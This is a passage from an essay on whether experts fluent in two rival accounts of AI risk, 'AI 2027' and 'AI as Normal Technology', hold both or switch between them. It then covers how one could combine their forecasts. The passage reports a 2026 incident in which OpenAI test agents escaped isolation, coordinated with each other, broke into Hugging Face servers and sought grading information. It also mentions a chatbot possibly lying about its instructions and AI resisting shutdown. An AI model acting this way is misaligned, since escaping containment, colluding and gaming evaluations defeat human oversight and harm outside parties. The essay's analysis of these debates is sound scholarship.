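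Rayo and Elga argue that rationality often requires thinking in ways that make the mind more unified. Egan agrees that unity is usually attractive but denies that it is always more rational. When people can't help forming some beliefs unreliably, keeping those beliefs in a separate fragment can limit the damage. He also compares two people with strong evidence for a claim. One denies it in every part of her life, while the other believes it in some situations and suspends judgement in the rest. The second is less unified but responds better to the evidence. If the pharmacist gave up one of her views just to stop losing money on tickets, she might keep the wrong one.

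## Does someone fluent in two accounts of AI risk hold both or alternate between them?

No trial can settle the debate about advanced AI within months, as one could settle whether a leaf shortens fevers, and people who follow the debate closely can often argue more than one side. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, published within two weeks of each other in April 2025, dominate the debate. They differ on what AI is as well as on what it will do.

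### What the two accounts claim

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. They expect superhuman AI to change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did, and they call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the 2020s. In this account, an advanced AI is an agent, and the main danger comes from its goals.

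The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, restated the argument about goals in July 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Early chatbots mostly learned to imitate human text, and they were nice when told to imitate a nice person. But companies want systems that can finish long tasks, so they also train them on coding, hacking and games, where success is what counts. Alexander argues that this second kind of training gives a system goals. It comes to "want" to succeed at its current task and to gain abilities that would make it more successful in general. If it then pursues success in ways its developers did not intend, it is misaligned.

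Kokotajlo and colleagues cite extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and their own forecasting records as evidence. Eli Lifland, for example, ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. In an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he said they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and thought specific hypotheses were useful even when any particular one was unlikely.

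*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the rival account, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They don't use "normal" to mean harmless. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the core of their thesis as a claim about causes. Many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society, and benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. Institutions therefore have many chances to intervene. Even an AI that improved its own design would still face external obstacles, such as regulation and organisations that are slow to change.

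Narayanan and Kapoor prefer evidence that measures the present. They point out, for instance, that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They distrust numbers about distant catastrophes. *At a glance* lists "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" among their most important essays.

| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
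|---|---|---|
| What AI is | an agent that may become more capable than people | a powerful general-purpose technology |
| What drives the risk | goals that training instils, and rapid self-improvement | how companies and institutions deploy and control AI |
| What counts as evidence | trends, war games, forecasting records | measured use, comparison with earlier technologies |
| Latest statement | the 2026 break-in shows misalignment of the predicted kind | the 2026 break-in is mainly a failure of security |

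Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a "tight bundle" of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, and predictions that reinforce each other. Hong and colleagues took a culture to be a much looser network. The "tight bundle" description may fit people who write essays about AI better than it fits others in the field.

### How tightly do experts' opinions go together?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference. About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. They rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, and Field looked for statements whose ratings were correlated.

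Three beliefs formed a cluster that Field calls "AI as controllable tool": future AIs will have no goals of their own, catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster includes the beliefs that advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These clusters only roughly match the two published accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and the survey did not ask about slow adoption, which is central to their view.

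Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, but the clusters are sets of statements and need not correspond to two groups of people. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, answers to one statement explain only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. Single survey items are noisy, so the real connections are probably closer, but "tight bundle" still seems too strong for this sample.

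The percentages support the same conclusion. In total, 77% of respondents agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, one from each cluster. They were not necessarily contradicting themselves, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. But a person can evidently accept views from both clusters without alternating between two complete outlooks.

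The survey also measured something close to fluency, which was how well respondents said they knew certain terms. One was "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of systems more capable than the people supervising them. Among those who said they knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Scepticism could also explain the unfamiliarity, because someone who finds the basic argument unconvincing has little reason to learn its vocabulary.

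About 10% of the people invited to take the survey responded, so those already interested in AI safety may be overrepresented. The sample also has too few safety researchers to represent their profession. Their nine average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people gave them. Most of the safety researchers surveyed had been in the fellowship programme where Field did the research.

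### One break-in and two explanations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had given some of them tasks they could not complete as intended. They were apparently looking for information about how OpenAI was grading them.

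The break-in is a natural counterpart to the drawing of the fish, because an observer can explain it by the agents' dispositions or by the test environment and the people who ran the test. Adherents of both accounts have published explanations, so we don't have to guess at them.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the incident by the AI's dispositions, calling it "textbook-perfect" evidence of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Others concerned about alignment read it similarly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the incident, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026).

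Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, call such incidents "primarily a security story". They argue that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, go further by objecting to the words "rogue" and "misaligned", because investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may overlook the test's design and management's decisions.

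The same fact can support either explanation. OpenAI said the models had been "hyper-focused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* treats this as reassuring because it suggests the software did what the test asked, without malice. Alexander grants that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, but he answers, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" To him, the danger is an agent that goes to extremes for a narrow goal.

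Viewers of the fish could judge only by movement. The agents left written records, but these have not settled the matter, because words that would reveal a person's motives are ambiguous when an agent writes them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of the incident as the rise and fall of secret AI "civilizations", drawing on logs in which one agent wrote "gut says… sacrifice". Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, replies that there is no evidence that the agent felt anything, and that the story distracts from the failures of people at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes a similar complaint from the neuroscientist Anil Seth.

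The comparison with the fish also fails because the published explanations don't force a choice, as the fish scale did. Alexander lists several facts about the situation, including that OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual guardrails and may have set up the test badly, but still blames misalignment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the incident has lessons about both alignment and security. These explanations are closer to the pupils' ratings of the boy who ate the cake.

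The agents' dispositions also differ from a fish's in where they came from. On Alexander's account, OpenAI's training would have produced them. Someone could therefore explain the break-in entirely by the agents' dispositions and still hold the company responsible for all of it.

The two accounts differ most in what they imply about the next system, and the two sides could disagree about this even if they agreed about every event in July. If known controls would have stopped these agents, companies that adopt and keep improving them have a good chance of stopping later ones. If the problem lies in what training instils, a more capable agent may find a way round better controls, and Alexander asks whether a smarter version would have covered its tracks.

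### Why passing as an adherent is not enough

Journalists often have to reason from a view without holding it. In 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and it told the writer Zeynep Tufekci that its instructions required this. The magazine Prospect suggested that either an engineer had made a mistake while carrying out Musk's wishes or Grok had lied to Tufekci about its instructions, and added that Kokotajlo might favour the second explanation. The writer could guess what an adherent would think without believing that chatbots lie.

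Suppose someone wrote two essays on the Hugging Face break-in, and readers of *AI 2027* accepted the first as the work of one of their own, while Narayanan and Kapoor's readers accepted the second. This would be good evidence that the writer is fluent in both accounts. It wouldn't show what the writer believes, because a convert from one account to the other could write both essays, and so could someone who believes neither.

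Even clever people fail this test. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Alexander's long reply to their essay mostly "talks past us", although they don't doubt his good faith. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. He answered that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. They say this misses the point, because they think human ability depends far more on tools and training than on biology. Alexander was also surprised that they said so little about AI systems improving themselves. A reader fluent in both accounts would know why he thinks self-improvement is decisive and why they think it hardly matters.

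Summarising a view is easier than being fluent in it. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes *AI 2027* as a warning that superhuman AI may discard humanity "or turn us into mindless pets". The summary is lively, but an adherent probably wouldn't choose those words.

### What might a fluent person believe?

An adviser who drafts safety rules for AI testing might spend Tuesdays with alignment researchers and Thursdays with security engineers, and both groups might think of her as one of their own. After hearing that another model had escaped, she would ask what its training rewarded when she was with the researchers, and who configured the network when she was with the engineers.

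Someone who uses one account of AI risk on Tuesdays and the other on Thursdays may have fragmented beliefs, in which case her expectations would change along with her vocabulary. We could test this by asking her privately each day how likely it is that, in the next year, agents will break out of a test environment that has passed an independent security review. This question is useful because the two accounts give different reasons for confidence in the review. If she says 60% on Tuesdays and 15% on Thursdays, week after week and with no fresh news, she is alternating between the accounts. Steady answers of 35% would suggest that she has one opinion, even if her vocabulary changes.

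Alternatively, she may believe the normal-technology account and accept the other as a working assumption. A person who designs a secure test has good reason to plan as if the agent will try to escape, even if she thinks it probably won't. We can therefore infer little about what someone expects from safety rules she wrote on that assumption.

Her attitude might also be somewhere between believing that AI will escape control and not believing it. She tells both groups that good security will be enough, and her estimates hardly change, but she has turned down a well-paid job at an AI company because she is afraid of what it is building.

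Or the adviser may simulate both accounts. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that "if the superintelligence argument is correct", AI could rapidly develop capabilities that strain the economy and government. One can work out such consequences at length without asserting that the argument is correct. If the adviser does only this, her estimate of the next escape must come from elsewhere, such as a count of past incidents.

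The account someone wants to be true may not be the one she believes. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens thinks the normal-technology essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, "myself included", and then argues against the essay. Someone can also feel more at home in one camp and still expect the future the other describes.

Bets are an awkward test here because the two accounts differ on what probabilities are useful for. If the adviser refuses to estimate the probability of human extinction, she may be applying Narayanan and Kapoor's standards of evidence rather than lacking an opinion. Questions about the next year avoid much of this difficulty, since Narayanan and Kapoor make checkable predictions themselves. They expected 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

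The adviser may also hold one part of an account steadily and alternate on another. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their arguments about the economy and about safety overlap very little, so a reader can coherently accept one set and not the other. She could firmly believe that businesses will adopt AI slowly and alternate only on whether its makers can control it.

### Where the comparison with biculturals fails

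Nobody grew up with either account. A migrant's child learns how to explain behaviour long before she can state a theory of it, but the adviser first met both accounts as arguments, when she was already an adult. By the strict definition, she might not have internalised either. Still, Martin and Shao's results suggest that late learning doesn't rule out switching. Several years of work among alignment researchers might give someone habits of interpretation that she no longer notices.

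The accounts are also explicit, unlike the implicit theories that Hong and colleagues studied. The adviser can compare the two essays line by line, and even if one account comes to mind first, she can consult the other. But each account may be partly implicit for its adherents. Narayanan and Kapoor found that people responsible for AI strategy in various industries had already been thinking along similar lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them.

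Most importantly, the two accounts make forecasts that events can prove wrong, unlike a cultural custom such as deferring to one's parents. The July break-in counted against part of the normal-technology account, which had located the risks in deployment, because these agents did their damage during testing. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had written that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". A year later, they say that control is not a solved problem, and admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

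We would hope for this from people who treat their account as a set of claims, but a person who alternates between accounts can avoid it. If the adviser thinks about the break-in only on Tuesdays, she can count it as a success for *AI 2027* and never ask what it means for the view she relies on that Thursday.

Forecasts correct people's views more slowly than this might suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the incidents support their view that AI's dangers grow gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. So both camps have claimed the same incidents as confirmation. Lifland reasonably explains that particular details of *AI 2027* may be unlikely, but this makes a missed detail weak evidence against the whole scenario. Data already exist on how fast AI is spreading, yet Narayanan and Kapoor observed in 2025 that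 each side seemed to grow more certain as more evidence came out.

### Where it may hold

Vocabulary is the most plausible cue. The same break-in can be called a "loss-of-control incident", an attack by "rogue agents" or a failure of containment, and each phrase suggests a different first question. Olson argues that words such as "thinking" and "wanting" bring in assumptions about what AI systems are. If she and Nguyen and colleagues are right, a headline could influence a reader's interpretation before they weigh any facts. However, neither tested their argument about language. People may equally choose "rogue" because they already believe the agents' dispositions were to blame.

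It is hard to tell from public discussion whether people hold both accounts or alternate between them. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* describes how people first discussed the agents' behaviour as getting round safeguards, and later as evidence that AI may be difficult to control. The new vocabulary may have changed minds, but outside investigators had also published findings in August that gave people a good reason to take the incident more seriously.

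Colleagues and audiences could also act as cues. After an afternoon with security engineers, the adviser would think of their questions more readily, but she would also know which answers they respect. As with bilinguals and their interviewers, we would have to separate what comes to her mind from what she thinks is polite to say.

Field came close to testing this experimentally. After rating the nine statements, respondents read one of four texts, assigned at random by a computer, and rated the statements again. The texts included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Concern about AI rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and very different texts had similar effects. Field takes this as evidence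 that experts have robust worldviews.

The result is weak evidence. Only 87 people continued after the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the changes in any two groups needed to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations to be significant. Respondents had also given their first answers only minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent. In any case, Field was testing persuasion. The texts presented arguments, and many readers did not know the safety literature, so they may have had no second account to switch to.

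The idea that people fluent in both accounts switch between them is a hypothesis based on an analogy with biculturals, and the best-known experiments on biculturals did not replicate. A direct test would start with people who had shown on an earlier day that they could argue for both accounts. Researchers would randomly assign them to explain terms from either alignment research or computer security, then give everyone the same plainly worded report of an unfamiliar incident. Participants would rate the agents' training and the company's precautions as separate causes, and bet privately on whether better precautions would prevent a repeat. If the choice of terms affected both the ratings and the bets, it would have changed what participants expected. If only the ratings changed, and only when participants knew that alignment researchers or security engineers would read them, tact would be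 the better explanation.

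## What would integrating two accounts of AI risk require?

Suppose the adviser notices that her forecasts depend on whom she is meeting and wants to fix this. She is estimating the chance that AI agents acting outside anyone's control will cause at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2035. Her estimate is 40% when she reasons from *AI 2027* (frame A) and 2% when she reasons from the normal-technology account (frame B). Reasoned integration requires a description of events that both sides would accept, a statement of where the accounts conflict, a rule for combining them, and a decision that doesn't change with her audience.

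### Describing events in shared terms

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in late 2025, is a start on the shared description. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and his coauthors from both sides revised it until they thought it represented their views. They first had to define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because people use the term for different things. They settled on AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

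With that definition, they could agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it won't be one if strong AGI arrives within the next decade. This turned much of their apparent dispute about the nature of AI into one about whether and when strong AGI will appear.

The definition solves only part of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and don't think anyone will develop it in a laboratory. If a company announced next year that it had built strong AGI, the two sides might disagree about whether it had. The adviser's question about damage is safer, because she can check a sum of money and a date without deciding what AI is.

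"Outside anyone's control" is a weaker part of her question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a similar difficulty with the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system holding off a powerful government, while someone who doesn't may imagine an incident that only technically meets the criteria. They are then forecasting different events. The adviser should decide beforehand what would count as outside anyone's control, for example agents that kept running for a day after their operator had tried to stop them.

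### Finding where the accounts conflict

*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI-risk arguments on the Lex Fridman Podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This helps the adviser because she has to handle each kind differently. She can settle a definition by choosing one and a factual question by looking for data, but data alone can't settle the moral question of how much present benefit to give up for future safety.

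The joint statement left mostly causal disagreements. The table shows some of its agreements next to what remained in dispute.

| Subject | Agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may outscore the best people on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | how much this tells us about real jobs |
| Strong AGI | probably not before 2029 | whether to expect it in the 2030s |
| Alignment | unsolved, and unsafe to rely on as the only defence | whether other controls will still work on AI far more capable than people |
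| Automated AI research | rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | whether automation would make progress that rapid |

The last row matters most. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team call their biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because they expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. If the team is right, the limits Narayanan and Kapoor observe in today's systems will soon stop mattering. Narayanan and Kapoor add a shortage of real-world data to the external obstacles they had already named.

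There is little sign that the discussions themselves changed anyone's forecast. Between April 2025 and the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035 and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, but they attribute these changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. Some of the group spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

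In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had tried a more systematic approach, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would change each of their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, and helped to produce some 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100.

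| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the skeptics. Six members lowered their forecasts, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

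By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as its adherents would have put them, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. The participants had become at least fairly fluent in the opposing account without moving towards it. Fluency in both accounts therefore does not by itself produce integration. But the researchers chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and people who disagreed less to begin with might have moved further.

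One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The gap narrows so little partly because a skeptic's possible future estimates have to average out at her present one. If she puts the catastrophe at 0.1%, she can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%.

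The two groups were much closer on a longer timescale. Asked about several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in human wellbeing, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the skeptics 30%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The conflict is therefore better described as a disagreement about how soon AI might turn out badly than about whether it will.

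The two groups also disagreed about what makes a good argument. The skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones. The adviser can record this disagreement, but no forecast that resolves by 2030 will settle it.

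Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when participants were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said the work had shown when their collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. Identifying where each view applies is closer to reasoned integration than a compromise figure would be.

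### Choosing a rule for combining them

If the adviser gives the two frames equal weight, the obvious rule is to average their probabilities:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%

Or she can take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.667, and 2% is odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. She multiplies the two, takes the square root and converts the result back into a probability:

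√(0.667 × 0.0204) = 0.117, and 0.117 ÷ 1.117 = 10.4%

One answer is twice the other, so she has to know what each rule assumes. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right formula depends on what the numbers represent and how their sources are related. Averaging is correct when only one of several alternatives applies and each is weighted by its probability. In their example, "Cambridge" in a question is equally likely to mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, its overall probability is 55%.

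The average therefore suits someone who makes the strong assumption that the accounts are rival descriptions of how AI works and that exactly one is right. If she instead thought there was a 20% chance that both were wrong, put the chance of disaster at 10% in that case, and split the remaining 80% equally between the two accounts, her answer would be 18.8%.

The geometric mean treats the 40% and the 2% as two reports about the same case. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right when, for instance, two sources with separate evidence both start from even odds and both exaggerate by reporting the square of the odds their evidence justifies. Frame A's 40% should then have been about 45%, and frame B's 2% (odds of 1 to 49) should have been 12.5% (odds of 1 to 7). The adviser has little reason to believe that any of these conditions holds. The two accounts draw on much of the same evidence,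 and hardly anyone would start out thinking a $100 billion disaster as likely as not.

A better argument for the geometric mean is that it has worked. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that it typically beats averaging on real data, perhaps because it gives more weight to low probabilities. The two methods give very different results for the final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%. Their average is 10.1%, and it would hardly change if the skeptics had said 0.0012% instead. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. But most research on forecasting, as Rosenberg and colleagues point out, concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, so the geometric mean's record may be a poor guide to questions about 2100.

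No formula for pooling probabilities has every property one might want. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, notes that averaging with fixed weights gives different answers depending on whether people take in new evidence before or after they pool their opinions. The geometric mean avoids this problem, but when two events can't both happen, their pooled probabilities may not add up to the pooled probability that one or the other happens. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a finding that no formula can avoid both problems. It also cites the reply, from the statistician Dennis Lindley among others, that a pooled figure isn't any individual's belief and needn't behave like one. That reply may reassure a committee, but it doesn't help the adviser, who wants a figure she can believe.

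She can avoid the problem with averaging by changing the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose that an observation has a probability of 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. If she makes it, the weight on A rises from 0.5 to 0.75:

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If the probabilities within each frame stay the same, her overall estimate rises from 21% to 30.5%:

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 2% = 30.5%

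If she looks and the expected thing hasn't happened, A's weight falls to one third and her estimate to 14.7%. She had a 40% chance of finding that it had happened and a 60% chance of finding that it hadn't, so the average of her two possible estimates is 0.4 × 30.5% + 0.6 × 14.7% = 21%. So she can't foresee on Tuesday whether her estimate will have risen or fallen by Thursday, unlike the pharmacist, whose switches were predictable.

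The probabilities within a frame can change. After the July 2026 break-in, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. Someone who shares their view might raise the 2% to 6%, which would bring the average under the new weights to 31.5%. The adviser has to ask which account the incident favours and whether it should change what each account implies, without counting the same evidence twice.

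### Who decides the weights?

The main objection to averaging is that the adviser has to choose the weights, and her choice may depend on which account she is using. Suppose she gives A 90% of the weight when she is thinking in A's terms and 10% when she is thinking in B's. Her combined estimate will be 36.2% in the first case and 5.8% in the second, so she is still alternating between the two accounts even though she applies the averaging rule correctly each time.

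If she gives the accounts equal weight, her estimate depends on how she counts them, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. If she split A into a version with fast progress and a version with slower progress, kept the 40% estimate for each, and weighted all three accounts equally, her overall estimate would rise from 21% to 27.3% without any new evidence.

Statisticians sometimes imagine a judge who treats everyone's opinions as evidence. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes this "supra Bayesian" as a real or fictitious person, inside or outside the group. But the judge needs opinions about which sources are reliable, and the two accounts disagree about that. A judge who accepts long theoretical arguments will favour A, and one who insists on measured evidence will favour B. A judge who relied on neither standard would have to find a third and defend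 it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves explain why a "middle ground" between the accounts is hard to find.

One reply is to let the weights depend on track records. Each account's adherents would forecast the same questions, and the weights would be updated by the calculation above. In principle this is the right answer, because both camps accept that a forecast can turn out wrong. In practice it works only if the forecasts differ, since an observation that is equally likely under A and B leaves the weights unchanged. The teams behind the two accounts had trouble finding anything in the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, though they said they were working on measures that would distinguish the two futures early.

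People also disagree about how to grade forecasts that have already come due. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a critic of *AI 2027* cites its authors' own estimate that progress has been about 65% of what they predicted. The critic objects that this figure mostly reflects measures like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The figure was 17% for "uplift", roughly how much AI speeds up research, and 80% for the revenue of leading AI companies. Someone who thinks uplift drives everything else will grade the scenario more harshly than someone who thinks money does. The adviser should therefore choose the measures before she sees the results.

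Both sides can also be wrong about the same forecast. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up to the institute's earlier forecasting tournament found that experts and superforecasters had both badly underestimated near-term progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This is a secondary account, and the tournament was separate from the adversarial collaboration. If the account is accurate, it is a reason to trust the skeptics' short-term judgement less, but it doesn't show that the concerned group is right about 2100.

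The other reply is to stop arguing about weights and look for policies that make sense under both accounts. To see when this works, suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the $100 billion loss in the adviser's event.

| Cost of the precaution | Frame A (40%) | Frame B (2%) | Average (21%) | Geometric mean of odds (10.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | worth it | worth it | worth it | worth it |
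| $15 billion | worth it | not worth it | worth it | not worth it |
| $50 billion | not worth it | not worth it | not worth it | not worth it |

She needs weights only when the cost lies between $2 billion and $40 billion, and the choice of formula matters only in part of that range. One of the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration reasoned similarly about a disaster that would kill 60% of humanity. The skeptic thought a 1% chance and a 25% chance called for the same response because both were "too damn high".

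The joint statement contains several policies of this kind. It says that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should evaluate the most advanced models during and after training, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection. It also calls for governments to build up their own technical expertise and to watch for secret, rapid gains in capability. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) likewise aims to turn a polarised argument into work on concrete strategies.

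But a list of shared policies may not cover decisions that require large sacrifices. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Larsen, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. The plan would make AI companies more transparent, which the joint statement also supports, but it would also slow research down, and the joint statement has nothing comparable. Someone voting on a delay has to decide how much weight each account deserves.

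### Reasons to keep the accounts separate

Averaging the probabilities from two accounts loses information about how events are related. Suppose two AI companies might each have a serious breakout next year. Each breakout has a probability of 40% under A and 2% under B, and within either account the two are independent. The chance of both is then 16% under A and 0.04% under B, or about 8% if the accounts get equal weight. Someone who kept only the average probability of 21% and treated the breakouts as independent would get 4.4%, which is too low by almost half. She would also leave her estimate for the second company at 21% after a breakout at the first. If she had kept both accounts, she would raise it to 38%, because the first breakout is strong evidence for A.

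Pettigrew notes, as an objection to averaging, that events everyone considers independent usually stop being independent in the average. In this example that is an advantage, because the first breakout really is evidence about the second. But the adviser can use this dependence only if she remembers the two models that produced the 21%.

In a related example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two political science professors he doesn't know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. He also asks each of them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes that possibility seriously, the man should probably ignore that professor's answer about residence too, but he will miss the warning if he averages only their answers about residence. Similarly, the adviser may learn more about how far to trust the 40% and 2% estimates from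 the reasons behind them than from the numbers.

Keeping the accounts apart also helps her remember to ask about both the training and the network, as an investigator should. If she had taught herself to think only in terms of a 21% risk, she might ask about neither. Similarly, a field may learn more if some people develop each account as far as it will go than if everyone holds the average view.

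These are good reasons to keep two models, but they don't justify two sets of decisions. The adviser can reason from A in the morning and B in the afternoon if she bets at the same price both times. If her price for a $100 ticket on the disaster is $21, it should be $21 whoever is asking, until she learns something new. She might reasonably say she doesn't know enough to name a single price, and buy only below $2 and sell only above $40. She would turn down a lot of bets, but no trader could exploit her, because those limits would also be the same every day.

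She can't decline to write the safety rules, though, because the laboratory is already running under other rules or none while it waits for hers. She has to write one plan, but it can include conditions. For example, it can require a second layer of isolation now and suspend tests if any agent gets through the first. If she sets those conditions in advance, the plan can change in response to evidence for either account, rather than every time she goes to a different meeting.

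She can still explain herself differently to each group. Alignment researchers may want to hear about goals and security engineers about access permissions, and it isn't dishonest to start with what each group cares about. Her colleagues' opinions can also be evidence. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030, perhaps because participants assumed that their peers would have a good reason. But if something a researcher tells her on Tuesday raises her estimate of the chance of a breakout, she should keep that higher estimate when she talks to the engineers on Thursday, and they should see the same change in her rules.
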